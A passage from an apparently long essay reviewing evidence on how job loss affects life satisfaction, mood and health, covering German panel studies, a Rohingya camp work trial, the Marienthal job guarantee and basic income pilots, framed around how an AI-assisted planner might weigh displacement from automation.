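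The answer affects a planner's estimate of the total harm. Two years out of work at 1.2 points a year comes to 2.4 points. A scar of 0.3 points a year for five years would add another 1.5, so a planner who left it out would miss more than a third of the total. If AI removes an occupation, many of its former workers may take a long time to find another job, and the harm during unemployment will then matter more than the scar.

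### Life satisfaction and daily mood

The results so far concern life satisfaction, mental health or death, but the results for mood are different. As the first section mentioned, unemployed people can feel as good over a day as employed people. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009) reported this in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*. In 2008 they interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and around Magdeburg.

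Each person divided the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast, the bus ride or an hour of television, and rated how strongly they had felt eight emotions during each one. An episode's net affect is the average of its positive ratings minus the average of its negative ratings. Knabe and colleagues weighted each episode's net affect by its length to get a score for the whole day.

The employed rated their lives at 7.1 and the unemployed at 4.6. Their net affect over the day was 4.23 and 4.24.

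Two differences between the employed and the unemployed cancelled out. The unemployed usually felt worse during the same kind of activity. If the employed had kept their timetable but felt as the unemployed did during activities other than work, their net affect score would have dropped by 0.45, which the researchers call the saddening effect. But the employed spent almost six hours a day on average at work, which had the lowest net affect of all their activities, 2.7 compared with 6.7 for socialising. The unemployed spent those hours on mostly more pleasant activities, which added 0.46 to their score, the time-composition effect. On Sundays, when few people work, the employed felt better than the unemployed.

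On its own, this study cannot establish that job loss leaves mood unchanged. It compares different people at one point in time, only about 15 per cent of the unemployed people approached agreed to take part, and the two groups had very different household incomes, 2,974 euros a month against 888. But the monthly panel, which follows the same people over time, produced a similar result. Lawes and colleagues asked its participants about their feelings through the day and found no immediate effect of unemployment on mood, even among those who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Hoang and Knabe, using British time-use diaries, found that the unemployed enjoyed their day slightly more than the employed. In some other diary studies, however, the unemployed were sadder and more often in pain, and surveys that ask people to remember the past few weeks tend to find somewhat worse moods after a job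 loss.

Knabe and colleagues suggest that people get used to unemployment in their daily feelings, helped by the extra free time, but still believe that a good life includes a job and judge their own lives by that standard. This could be a reason to distrust life satisfaction as a measure, since it may reflect an attitude to work that a society could change. One could also argue that people who wanted to be useful and aren't have lost something, even if their days are pleasant. A system's designer has to choose between these views, although the data can't show which is right. If the system maximised only mood, it would treat most job losses as causing little or no harm.

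Lawes and colleagues also measured eudaimonic wellbeing, people's sense of meaning and growth, and found that job loss had no immediate effect on it either. That is somewhat surprising if shared purpose is one of the main things a job provides. The sense of purpose may take longer than a few months to fade, or people may have stopped finding much purpose in jobs they expected to lose.

### Jahoda and Fryer

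In Jahoda's theory, a job imposes structure and purpose on people from outside. David Fryer thought this theory portrayed people as too passive. In his 1986 account, people are agents who plan, take initiative and try to shape their own future. He argued that unemployment hurts them mainly because poverty and insecurity stop them from carrying out their plans, and less because they lose the timetable a job provides.

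The two theories lead to opposite conclusions about the claims handler, who still receives her full 3,000 euros a month. If the payment is secure for life, Fryer's theory implies that she has kept most of what matters and can plan more freely than before. Jahoda's theory implies that she has lost five things that the payment doesn't replace.

Panel studies find that unemployment does much harm even when income is held constant. This does not settle the question in Jahoda's favour, because the income held constant is what the household receives at the time of the interview. A man whose wife has taken on extra hours, or whose benefits are generous this year, may have the same household income as before and no idea how he will pay the rent next year. His worry about the rent is a financial harm, but $\gamma$ includes it along with the loss of status and routine.

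Expectations seem to matter a great deal. Lawes and colleagues cite a study in which unemployed people with good job prospects were more satisfied than employed people who thought they might soon lose their jobs. *Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related changes in subjective well-being* (Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,540 German jobseekers and found that life satisfaction fell most among those who did not expect to find work again. Traits such as autonomy and a sense of mastery made little difference. Browning and Heinesen found that plant closures raised mortality more where local unemployment was high. This fits an explanation based on money and prospects better than one based on status, because unemployment should carry less shame where it is common.

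In 2001, Peter Creed and Stuart Macintyre tested the theories against each other in a survey of unemployed Australians, which Chan and colleagues summarise. Financial strain predicted wellbeing better than anything else. Status, time structure and shared purpose also helped predict it, while social contact and regular activity did not. The meta-analysis by Paul and colleagues in the first section showed the same pattern on a much larger scale. Both theories therefore seem partly right.

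Financial strain, though, reflects how people judge their finances, not how much money they have. Two people with the same 900 euros may report different levels of strain, and depression can affect those answers as easily as answers about time structure. Evidence from policy is less open to this objection. According to Chan and colleagues, when US states paid more generous unemployment benefits, unemployment harmed people's self-rated health less and raised their risk of suicide by less. Money therefore protects people to some extent, but deaths still rose after closures in Denmark despite its comparatively generous welfare system.

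Some apparent latent benefits of work may also be indirect effects of income. Unemployed people in Europe take part less in clubs and in outings that cost money, and the research that Chan and colleagues review attributes this largely to financial hardship rather than to losing the workplace as somewhere to meet. In the German diaries, unemployed people spent more time socialising than employed people, an hour and 42 minutes a day compared with 53 minutes. They may see different people, since unemployed people often mix mainly with others who have no job, and some avoid old acquaintances out of shame. Still, a planner that counted social contact as a fixed loss from displacement would probably count part of the income loss twice.

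For someone with a secure income, then, $\gamma$ is likely to overstate the loss, because it includes financial worries she doesn't have. Yearly panels can also make the loss look smaller than it was, because they often take their "before" reading when people already expect to lose their jobs.

### How much money would make up for a lost job?

With estimates of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, one can calculate the income that would return an unemployed person to their earlier satisfaction. Let $m$ be the number by which income $y$ has to be multiplied. Satisfaction while unemployed on the higher income must equal satisfaction in work on the old one:

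$$a + \beta \ln(my) - \gamma = a + \beta \ln y.$$

The terms $a$ and $\beta \ln y$ appear on both sides and cancel, leaving $\beta \ln m = \gamma$, so

$$m = e^{\gamma/\beta}.$$

Winkelmann and Winkelmann published several versions of their model. The scale of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ differs from that of the 0 to 10 ratings, but only the ratio between $\beta$ and $\gamma$ matters here.

| Version of the model | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Income multiplied by |
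|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, same men over time | 0.958 | 0.130 | 1,590 |
| First three years only | 0.900 | 0.165 | 234 |
| Dividing line at 5 instead of 8 | 1.174 | 0.320 | 39 |
| Comparing different men | 0.892 | 0.230 | 48 |

The claims handler would need about 4.8 million euros a month under the main model and about 118,000 under the version with the lowest multiple. Winkelmann and Winkelmann give the answer as roughly 7, which is $\gamma/\beta$ without the exponential. They treat every additional 100 per cent of income as worth the full $\beta$, but in a logarithmic model, each extra euro is worth less than the last. Their estimates imply that income would have to double between ten and eleven times.

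Calculations like these are too sensitive to small errors in $\beta$ to be taken literally, because $\beta$ is in the denominator of an exponent. The standard error of $\beta$ in the main model is 0.056, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.24. With $\gamma$ unchanged, income would have to be multiplied by 54 at the top of that range and by a 21-digit number at the bottom.

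The estimate of $\beta$ may also be too low, because it relies on changes in people's income from one year to the next. Some of those changes are reporting errors, and random errors pull the estimate towards zero. Others are temporary, like a bonus or a month of short hours, and people may reasonably not rate their lives differently because of them. A permanent rise in income could matter much more.

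A higher $\beta$ reduces the multiple in two ways: each euro has more effect, and lost income explains more of the harm, leaving less for $\gamma$. The next table assumes that unemployment halves income, which is close to the German estimates of the time, and keeps the total harm at the size the main model implies. Only the first value of $\beta$ is an estimate; the others are two, three and five times as large.

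| $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Income multiplied by | Share of harm not explained by lost income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.96 | 1,590 | 91% |
| 0.26 | 0.87 | 28 | 83% |
| 0.39 | 0.78 | 7.3 | 74% |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 57% |

Doubling $\beta$ cuts the claims handler's compensation from 4.8 million euros a month to about 84,000, and multiplying $\beta$ by five cuts it to 7,500. The share of the harm that remains after accounting for income, shown in the last column, changes far less. It stays above half even when $\beta$ is five times the published estimate. In an earlier paper on the same German survey, *Happiness and unemployment*, Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1995) put this share at well above three quarters. The share is more dependable than any compensating sum, though it still includes the financial insecurity that Fryer emphasised.

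The formula has other weaknesses that a better estimate of $\beta$ would not fix. It assumes that the logarithmic curve continues far beyond the incomes in the data, but no one in the survey saw their income multiplied by anything near 1,590. It also assumes that some amount of money can make up for the loss of work, but more money may do nothing for a person who wants others to depend on them. The result also depends on the choice of measure. If the measure is average mood over the day, $\gamma$ is about zero in the German data, so $m$ is about $e^0 = 1$ and the claims handler needs no compensation beyond the pay she already gets.

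A planner that used the main model's numbers in its objective would absurdly value one person's job at millions of euros a month. It would block almost any automation that threatened that job, however much everyone else would gain from cheaper insurance. A planner that left out the harm beyond lost income would make the opposite mistake and count the person's displacement as a gain. The panel evidence is good enough to reject that conclusion for the average person who loses a job involuntarily, at least if life satisfaction is the measure. Researchers would have to give people a secure income to find out how much of the harm it would repair, and some experiments have begun to do this.

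## Experiments that compare paid work with cash

To find out how much of a job's value lies in its pay, a researcher could take people without work and divide them at random into three groups. One group gets nothing, one gets money, and one gets a job that pays the same amount of money. Because chance decides who ends up where, the groups should be alike on average in health and temperament, which is the problem that panel studies have to work around. The analysis is then simple:

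$$Y_i = a + c\,\text{Cash}_i + w\,\text{Work}_i + e_i.$$

$Y_i$ is person $i$'s wellbeing at the end of the trial. $\text{Cash}_i$ is 1 for people in the cash group and 0 for everyone else, and $\text{Work}_i$ is defined the same way for the work group. The effect of money alone is $c$, and the effect of a paid job, including the money, is $w$. The difference $w - c$ is what the job adds beyond its pay, and it would be zero if money could fully replace a job.

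### Paid work in a refugee camp

The cleanest trial of this kind took place in southern Bangladesh, among Rohingya refugees who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) recruited 745 refugees aged 18 to 45 who had not worked in the previous two weeks. Refugees have no legal right to work in Bangladesh, and only 11 per cent of the sample had worked in the previous month.

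For eight weeks, 165 people received 50 taka a week (about 60 US cents) for answering a short survey. Another 165 received 450 taka a week for the same survey. The remaining 415 got a job that paid 150 taka a day for an average of three days a week, or 450 taka a week. Workers walked round their part of the camp four times a day and recorded on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours per working day. The researchers checked the sheets and could withhold pay for bad work, but rarely did, so the cash and work groups received almost exactly the same amount.

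Hussam and colleagues combined seven measures into one index: depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control over one's life, and sense of stability. The index rose by 0.21 units in the work group and 0.06 in the cash group, compared with the group that got almost nothing. The difference between work and cash was statistically significant, but the effect of cash alone was not. Depression, which affected 78 per cent of the sample at the start, became ten percentage points less common among the workers. Its severity fell by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 in a separate trial that gave Rohingya mothers 44 weekly counselling sessions. Workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests.

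Taken at face value, the estimates are 0.21 for $w$ and 0.06 for $c$, so about 70 per cent of the job's benefit came from something other than the pay. This is consistent with the German panel, in which 57 to 91 per cent of the harm was not explained by lost income. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the people and the measures were so different.

Life satisfaction was an exception because it rose clearly in both groups. A designer who measured only life satisfaction would have concluded that cash works fairly well. In the German studies, however, the harm of unemployment was clearest in life satisfaction. Planners therefore can't assume that one measure will detect the non-financial value of work in every setting.

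The researchers also tested whether the workers valued the job. After eight weeks, when any novelty should have worn off, they asked each worker for the lowest wage at which they would work one more week, with real work and pay depending on the answer. About two thirds were willing to work for nothing (66 per cent according to the abstract, 69 per cent according to the introduction). Of these, 77 per cent still chose unpaid work when the alternative was an easy activity that paid 200 taka, more than a day's wage. So roughly half of all the workers would give up money to work, which nobody would do under the utility formulas that the tax planners use.

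Some workers may have hoped that goodwill would lead to another job later. To test how much this hope mattered, Hussam and colleagues gave randomly selected workers a certificate that would strengthen a job application. The certificate made no measurable difference to wellbeing, though the researchers accept that they can't entirely rule out that such hopes played a part.

There is little evidence that the job helped in the ways Jahoda's theory would predict, by giving people company, a timetable and a shared purpose. Workers did not reorganise the rest of their day, and the researchers found little sign that the social side of the job or its usefulness to the community explained the gains. The clearest change was that workers felt more valuable to their families. That is closest to status on Jahoda's list, although it concerns people's standing at home rather than in society. People also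 already had company in the camp, since a typical man in the sample spent three hours a day socialising, mostly at tea stalls.

### From the camp to a rich country

The refugees had few other ways to get what a job provides. They could not enrol in a course, take up a hobby that cost money or move to a livelier town, and the typical man sat completely idle for two and a half hours a day. Seven or eight hours of work a week may do much more for them than for the claims handler, who could fill a free Tuesday in many ways. This is a good reason to expect a smaller $w - c$ in a rich country.

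The effect of job scarcity is harder to interpret. If unemployment carries less shame where it is common, having a job should matter less in the camps than in Germany. But a job that few people have may bring unusual prestige. If the gain in self-worth came from being one of the few earners in the block, it would shrink once everybody had a job. The same uncertainty would apply to a region where AI had eliminated most jobs.

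The trial is also a weak test of Fryer's theory because it lasted only eight weeks. The researchers estimated that the cash was enough to at least double what a refugee could consume in a week, but it didn't give anyone a secure income to plan a life around. A permanent payment might have done far more. The trial was also too short to show whether the benefits of work would last.

Women made up less than a third of the sample and took part only if their husbands allowed it, so the results are less informative about women in the camps than about men. The results also may not apply to displaced workers, because everyone in the trial gained a job rather than lost one. People who have held a job for twenty years may miss it more than a newcomer enjoys it, or they may be glad to stop working.

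Hussam and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and warn against assuming the effects would be the same size elsewhere. But their result, even from a single population, is enough to refute the claim that work is always a burden people bear for pay.

### The job guarantee in Marienthal

The original Marienthal study examined the effects of unemployment after the local factory closed. Ninety years after the closure, the public employment service of Lower Austria ran a programme that offered people work instead. From October 2020 to March 2024, every resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, who had been unemployed for at least nine months was offered a job. Kasy and Lehner helped design the programme and evaluated it.

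Participants trained for about eight weeks. Some then found work with ordinary employers, often with a wage subsidy, and the rest joined a new social enterprise that did carpentry, gardening, tailoring and renovation. The jobs paid at least the minimum wage in the relevant collective agreement, around 1,500 euros a month. One 60-year-old man, who had sent more than 600 applications in three years, went to work documenting the history of Marienthal with the local museum. Everyone offered a job after the training accepted it, although they could have refused and kept their benefits. This is weaker evidence than the refugees' choice, because these jobs paid more than the benefits.

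The evaluation makes three comparisons. For the first, Kasy and Lehner matched the 62 people who were eligible at the start in pairs by age, education, health and work history, then drew lots to decide which member of each pair would start a job in December 2020 and which in April 2021. At the time of the February 2021 survey, the early starters had jobs and the late starters were only beginning their training, so differences between the two groups should reflect the jobs.

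The late starters knew their turn was coming, however, and hope alone may have lifted their spirits. Kasy and Lehner therefore also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns without a guarantee. They also built a "synthetic control" to estimate what would have happened in Gramatneusiedl without the programme. This was a weighted average of other towns whose unemployment had tracked Gramatneusiedl's for ten years. They published the weights before the programme began, so they could not choose a flattering comparison afterwards.

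The table shows effects on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The number in brackets is the standard error. An effect smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Early minus late starters, February 2021 | Participants minus people in other towns, February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic security | 0.15 (0.06) | 0.12 (0.04) |
| Latent and manifest benefits of work | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.13 (0.03) |
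| Change in wellbeing | 0.13 (0.08) | 0.18 (0.05) |
| Social status | −0.01 (0.05) | 0.13 (0.03) |
| Social inclusion | 0.24 (0.20) | 0.07 (0.10) |
| Fewer symptoms of depression | 0.05 (0.07) | 0.04 (0.05) |
| Physical health | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.06 (0.04) |

Early starters had an average income of 1,280 euros a month, compared with 888 euros for late starters. They also scored higher on the combined index of latent and manifest benefits, but that index includes financial strain, which improved more than any of the latent benefits. Social recognition rose by 0.14 and activity by 0.11. Kasy and Lehner's conclusion also lists large gains in time structure, social contact and collective purpose. In the randomised comparison, those gains were 0.05, 0.09 and 0.06, and each could be due to chance. Only 43 people answered these questions, so real effects of that size could have gone undetected, and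 the trial is weak evidence either way on time structure, the benefit for which the original study is best known.

Social status did not differ between early and late starters because it had already risen among the late starters, who scored 0.12 higher than people in the other towns before they started work in the programme. The promise of a job, or the attention that came with the training, seems to have raised their status. This fits the German finding that unemployed people's expectations strongly affect their life satisfaction, and it suggests that a credible offer of work may help people even before they start.

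The lack of a clear effect on physical health is partly reassuring, because participants who were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted would probably have reported better health too. Kasy and Lehner did not expect a few months of work to change anyone's health. Ahammer, Halla and colleagues (2026), in *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, likewise found no measurable short-run health effects from a temporary job guarantee. Neither result contradicts the evidence that plant closures raise mortality, since a new job after years of unemployment may not undo the damage, or not quickly.

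Long-term unemployment in the town fell by about 1.5 percentage points, more than in any of the 25 comparison towns. Short-term unemployment did not clearly rise, so there is no sign that the guaranteed jobs took work from other people. Over three and a half years, participants were employed for 771 days on average, compared with 216 for similar people elsewhere. Most of the difference came from the subsidised jobs.

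### Whether the extra money explains the gains

The Marienthal trial had no cash group. Participants got a job and about 44 per cent more income at the same time, so the trial estimates $w$ but not $c$. Kasy and Lehner argue that 390 euros a month is unlikely to explain effects as large as the trial's, and they cite studies in which cash transfers had little or no effect on wellbeing. Their argument is reasonable, but it relies on estimates of $c$ from other people in other countries.

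The study's figures also allow a rough check on whether the extra money produced the benefits. In February 2021, early starters had about 394 euros a month more than unemployed people in the other towns and scored 0.12 higher on the index of latent and manifest benefits. A year later, participants as a whole had only about 136 euros a month more but scored 0.13 higher. If the money had produced the difference in scores, that difference should have shrunk too. The check is rough because the second survey includes the late starters and only about a third of the people approached in the other towns replied. Fryer's explanation also remains possible. The participants' advantage in economic security fell much less than their advantage in income, from 0.17 to 0.12, and a person with a guaranteed job may feel better mainly because they no longer worry about next year.

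Estimates of the cost have changed as data came in. A 2023 briefing from INET Oxford, an economics research institute, forecast that the programme would cost 29,841 euros per person a year, about the same as a year of unemployment benefit, which costs the Austrian state 30,000 euros. In their 2025 draft, Kasy and Lehner reported actual spending of 1,092 euros per person a month, compared with 850 in the other towns, where most of the money went on benefits. The version accepted for publication in 2026 puts the programme's cost at 237 euros per participant a month and the rise in participants' income at 102 euros.

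The choice of welfare measure matters a great deal given these last two figures. If the state had simply given each participant the 237 euros, their income would have risen by more than twice as much, so a planner that maximised income would choose cash. The job guarantee is the better choice only if recognition, activity and everything else that came with the job were worth at least 135 euros a month to a participant. The gains in the survey make that plausible, but nobody asked these participants how much pay they would give up to keep their jobs, a question Hussam and colleagues did ask in the camps.

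### A thousand dollars a month

People in the AI industry most often propose cash as the remedy for job displacement. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) recount that Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, argued in 2016 that technology might make a universal basic income necessary and that somebody should test the idea on a smaller scale first. He later helped fund one of the largest basic income trials, run by the non-profit OpenResearch.

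*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024; revised January 2026) reports the results of a trial that enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with household incomes of up to three times the federal poverty line. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received 1,000 dollars a month, and the other 2,000 received 50 dollars a month. The payments were unconditional. Average household income had been about 29,900 dollars a year, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 per cent.

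The payments reduced the share of people in work by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar transferred, the household's other income fell by around 28 cents. People used most of the freed time for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues examined job quality in detail and could rule out even small improvements. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but not clearly more likely to start one.

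In the first year, recipients reported higher wellbeing on every component measured, including life satisfaction and the balance of good and bad feelings. In the second year, the gains were smaller and could have been due to chance. By the end, the estimated effects were slightly negative, but these could also have been due to chance. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in the same trial. Stress fell and access to food improved, both by a good deal but only briefly, and mental health was no better after the first year.

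Vivalt and colleagues link the fading gains to hedonic adaptation. That may be right, but the first year of payments was also the worst of the pandemic, when an extra thousand dollars may have relieved fears that later eased for everyone. Recipients also seem to have saved very little. The researchers estimate that over the three years their assets grew by between nothing and 2,000 dollars and their debts by 1,000 to 2,000. The final survey took place in the spring, when recipients with no more savings than before had reason to worry about the payments stopping in October, a worry that payments for life would not create.

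The results also show little about life without work. At the start, 58 per cent of participants had jobs, and most of those who received the money carried on working. If the extra 4.1 per cent of people who were out of work each lost 1.2 points of life satisfaction, as German men did when they became unemployed, the average for the whole group would fall by only 0.05 points, too little to notice. Most of these people had also chosen to work less, and someone who leaves a bad job because they can afford to is in a very different position from someone whose occupation has disappeared.

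Other American trials have been shorter or less generous. Landry (2024) reviewed pilots that lasted between nine months and three years. He found that they did not transform recipients' lives, and he found little evidence that recipients started valuable businesses or went back to school. He treats the pilots as evidence about temporary cash rather than a permanent basic income.

### The German basic income pilot

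A German trial had much more favourable results. It paid randomly chosen people 1,200 euros a month for three years, again without conditions. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), an Economics for Inclusive Prosperity research brief by Kasy and Lehner, summarises the findings, which Kasy and the trial's other researchers published in 2025.

The payments had essentially no effect on whether people had jobs. Recipients shifted slightly towards part-time work, which cost the state about 90 euros a month per recipient in lost taxes and contributions. Their mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose all improved greatly, and a substantial part of the improvement remained after the payments ended. They also saved more, gave more away, slept more and spent more time with friends.

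Kasy and his co-authors attribute the difference from the American results to how generous and predictable the payments were. They argue that money improves people's lives when there is enough of it, for long enough, to let them change something, and that it does so mainly by giving them a greater sense of autonomy. Some of the shorter North American pilots fit this explanation. The OpenResearch trial is harder to reconcile with it, because it also paid a large sum on a fixed schedule for three years.

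The two trials differed in how far the money went. The average American participant lived in a household of three, and 57 per cent had children at home, so the 1,000 dollars often had to help support several people. The American recipients were also poor, while Economics for Inclusive Prosperity describes the Germans as people from the wider population without the accumulated disadvantages of the long-term unemployed. People whose rent is already covered can save a transfer, but those behind on rent and car payments may spend it all and be just as financially vulnerable when it stops. The Germans' extra savings would help to explain why their gains outlasted the payments.

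How people spent their time suggests the same explanation. The Germans saw more of their friends, whereas the Americans' diaries showed no meaningful change in whom they spent time with. But people weren't randomly assigned to save money or meet friends, so saving and seeing friends may be results of feeling better rather than causes of it. Differences in health insurance and other public support could matter too. With only two trials that differ in many ways, we can't tell which difference was decisive.

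In Germany, money improved recipients' sense of purpose without any change in employment. This is the experiment's most interesting result on whether money can replace a job, and it supports Fryer's theory over Jahoda's. But recipients could keep whatever work they had, so money may strengthen the sense of purpose of people with jobs without providing it to people who have lost theirs.

### Different policies for different people

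In their brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, Kasy and Lehner argue that a job guarantee and a basic income suit different people, although supporters of each often treat the two as rivals. Cash gives people security and more control over their lives, which is most of what someone with reasonable prospects needs. It does not by itself provide a timetable, recognition or a place among other people. Those who have been out of work for years, often with health problems, may be unable to get these things on their own and would gain more from a job. Participants in Gramatneusiedl had been unemployed for an average of about four and a half of the previous ten years. Kasy and Lehner therefore propose a basic income as a minimum for everyone and guaranteed jobs for those who need them.

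If people choose what is best for them, valuing work does not justify forcing them to do it. Anyone who would benefit from a job can take one without being made to, so work requirements affect only those who would rather do something else. The requirements could therefore increase employment without improving welfare, even if employment generally improves welfare. But people may not always choose what is best for them. For example, someone who is depressed after five years without work may turn down a job that would help them. In Gramatneusiedl, everyone who received a job offer accepted it, which gives some support to relying on choice, but attendance at the training had been compulsory.

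The claim that the policies suit different people is plausible, but it rests on comparing separate trials. Long-term unemployed Austrians did well with jobs, and Germans from the wider population did well with cash. The Austrian trial didn't test cash, which might have worked equally well, and the German trial didn't test jobs. The trial in the camps compared both policies among similar people, and work did better, but its participants were far more disadvantaged than anyone in the European trials. Testing the claim would require randomly offering either a job or cash to people in both groups, the long-term unemployed and the wider population, and checking whether the better option differs between them.

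### No trial of permanent displacement

None of these trials put anybody in the claims handler's position, with her occupation gone for good and her old pay guaranteed. All the payments were temporary, and the cash trials in the United States and Germany mostly paid people who could still work, many of whom did. The trials in Bangladesh and Austria gave jobs to people who had none.

These features bias the results in opposite directions, and there is no obvious way to work out the net effect. Temporary money is less reassuring than a permanent income, so the trials may understate how well cash could protect a displaced worker. But recipients who still have a job, or could get one, keep the latent benefits of work while the money comes in, so their wellbeing may overstate how good life on cash alone would be.

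A direct test would compare three groups of people who had lost their jobs to automation. One group would receive their old pay for life, another would receive the same pay for a guaranteed job, and the third would get ordinary unemployment benefit. Researchers would have to follow them for many years. At 3,000 euros a month, twenty years of payments to 500 people would cost 360 million euros, roughly fifty times the budget of the Austrian programme. Even this trial would not show what happens when most people in a region stop working, because the participants' neighbours would still have jobs. If most people stopped, there would be more company during the day, but it might also become harder for anyone to feel needed.

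| Trial | What it varied | What it measured | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohingya camps: Hussam and colleagues | Almost no money, cash, or a part-time job with equal pay, for eight weeks | Seven psychosocial measures, illness, memory, willingness to work unpaid | Whether the advantage of work lasts, or holds where people have other things to do |
| Gramatneusiedl: Kasy and Lehner | An earlier or later start in a guaranteed job; a town with the guarantee against towns without it | Income, latent benefits, status, wellbeing, health, local unemployment | How much of the gain came from higher or more secure income |
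| Texas and Illinois: Vivalt and colleagues, Miller and colleagues | 1,000 or 50 dollars a month for three years | Work, earnings, use of time, wellbeing, health | The effect of permanent payments, or of cash on people who cannot return to work |
| German pilot: Economics for Inclusive Prosperity | 1,200 euros a month for three years, or no such payment | Employment, mental health, life satisfaction, purpose | Whether cash gives a sense of purpose to people who have lost their work for good |

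## Who suffers from losing work and who does not

West German men who lost their jobs in the 1980s rated their lives about 1.2 points lower on average. The average would be the same if a hundred men had each lost 1.2 points, or if thirty had each lost 4 points and seventy had lost nothing. The total harm is the same in both cases, but the difference matters to an employment office with only thirty places in a job guarantee. In the second case, if the office gave out the places at random, about 21 would go to men who had lost nothing.

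The average also comes from a selected group. Statisticians count people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and are looking for it. A displaced worker who stops looking because she finds she likes being at home is no longer counted, and neither is one who gives up in despair. The harm measured among the unemployed may therefore be a poor estimate of the harm to everyone AI displaces.

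Chan and colleagues compared the unemployed with other people who live without a job or could afford to, such as retirees, lottery winners and spouses who depend on a partner's income. They attributed the differences between these groups to three factors. The first is choice, including control over life after stopping work as well as the decision to stop. The second is whether people have other sources of the latent benefits of work. The third is social context, meaning what others expect of someone without a job and what support the state provides.

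### Choosing to stop

Most people cope well with retirement, even though it ends their job as completely as displacement does. In a study by Mo Wang that Chan and colleagues summarise, about 70 per cent of retirees reported much the same wellbeing before and after. Another 25 per cent declined and then recovered, and 5 per cent, often people with stressful or unhappy working lives, improved steadily. Wang found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently, although the sample included only people who lived for about eight years or more after retiring.

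However, between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees feel they were forced to stop working, for example by ill health, job loss or the need to care for a relative. They have lower physical and mental wellbeing than people who chose to retire, even in studies that account for differences in health, income and earlier jobs. Chan and colleagues liken their losses to those of the unemployed. This is hard to reconcile with Wang's result unless most forced retirees eventually recover or were missing from Wang's sample. It is also unclear whether being forced to retire causes the lower wellbeing, because people who are miserable in retirement may be more likely to remember their exit as forced.

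In one study, mothers' wellbeing similarly depended most on whether their situation matched their wishes. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, even compared with those who worked only for the money and would rather have been at home. A system that recorded only whether these women were employed would miss whether they wanted a job.

Lottery winners are freer than almost anyone to choose whether to work, and in American and Swedish studies 85 to 89 per cent of them kept working. This is weaker evidence for the value of work than it may seem, because winners who stay keep their wages and so don't have to choose between the money and the job. The average prize in the Swedish study was also just under 400,000 dollars, or 20,000 a year over twenty years, which few people could retire on. In one of the American studies, though, the average was 7.2 million dollars, and even the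 winners who kept working had won 5.2 million on average. Many winners used the money to work more flexibly. Some in Sweden took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time, and others cut their hours. Winners were most likely to stay if they felt that work was central to who they were or had rewarding jobs.

A choice that suits someone today can put them at financial risk later. When couples divorce after the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent, largely because more of the women had given up paid work to raise children. A homemaker may rate her life at 8 every year until the marriage ends, and those ratings would not show the risk. Chan and colleagues see a similar danger when people depend on a state, as in the Gulf countries that long gave most of their working citizens public jobs. The claims handler faces a similar risk if a single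 fund pays her 3,000 euros and she could no longer earn a living if the payments stopped.

### What people do instead

Some retirees replace much of what their job gave them, and volunteering is the best-studied substitute. Older people who volunteer tend to have higher life satisfaction, a stronger sense of purpose and better health. In some studies, one hour a week makes a difference, with little further gain beyond two. The benefits are larger when people feel appreciated. Healthy and sociable people are also more likely to volunteer, so simple comparisons exaggerate the effect. Even so, the low threshold suggests that people may not need forty hours of organised activity a week to get most of the routine and purpose a job gave them.

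Caring for relatives has more mixed effects. Grandparents who babysit occasionally generally have better mental health, but those who raise a grandchild have more stress and lower wellbeing, and grandfathers suffer more than grandmothers. Recording only that someone "provides care" would not distinguish these two groups of grandparents.

How much people need to replace when they lose work depends on the job they had. Retirement slightly lowers people's sense of purpose on average, but often raises it among people of lower socioeconomic status, or whose jobs were physically demanding and left them little say. Someone who leaves such a job on full pay may have gained time for something better. Retirement also appears to cause a decline in memory and other mental abilities that work had kept in use. Ratings of purpose and satisfaction can miss this decline, because a retiree can be content while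 it happens. Chan and colleagues cite a study that used differences in countries' retirement rules to separate the effect of retirement from that of ageing, and later research in Britain and the United States that confirmed it.

### The expectation to work

Retirees also differ from the unemployed in that other people don't expect them to work. An ideal test of how much this matters would change that expectation and nothing else in a person's life. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) came close to this in *Changing Identity* by following people in Germany who had been out of work for at least two years and then retired, which changed their status from unemployed to retired while they remained without a job.

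| | Year before retirement | First year of retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, previously employed | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Life satisfaction, previously unemployed | 6.12 | 6.47 |
| Monthly income, previously employed | 1,944 euros | 1,880 euros |
| Monthly income, previously unemployed | 1,208 euros | 1,283 euros |

Average satisfaction did not change among 2,115 people who retired from a job, although their daily lives changed a lot. Among 696 long-term unemployed people, satisfaction rose by 0.35 points, even though their days stayed much the same and their income, after tax and adjusted for household size, rose only 6 per cent.

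Hetschko and colleagues explain this with a theory by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, in which part of a person's utility comes from living up to the norms of the social group they belong to. If $I$ stands for this identity utility, the theory predicts

$$I(\text{working age, no job}) < I(\text{working age, job}) = I(\text{retired, no job}).$$

An unemployed person who retires moves from the left-hand side to the right-hand side without doing anything differently.

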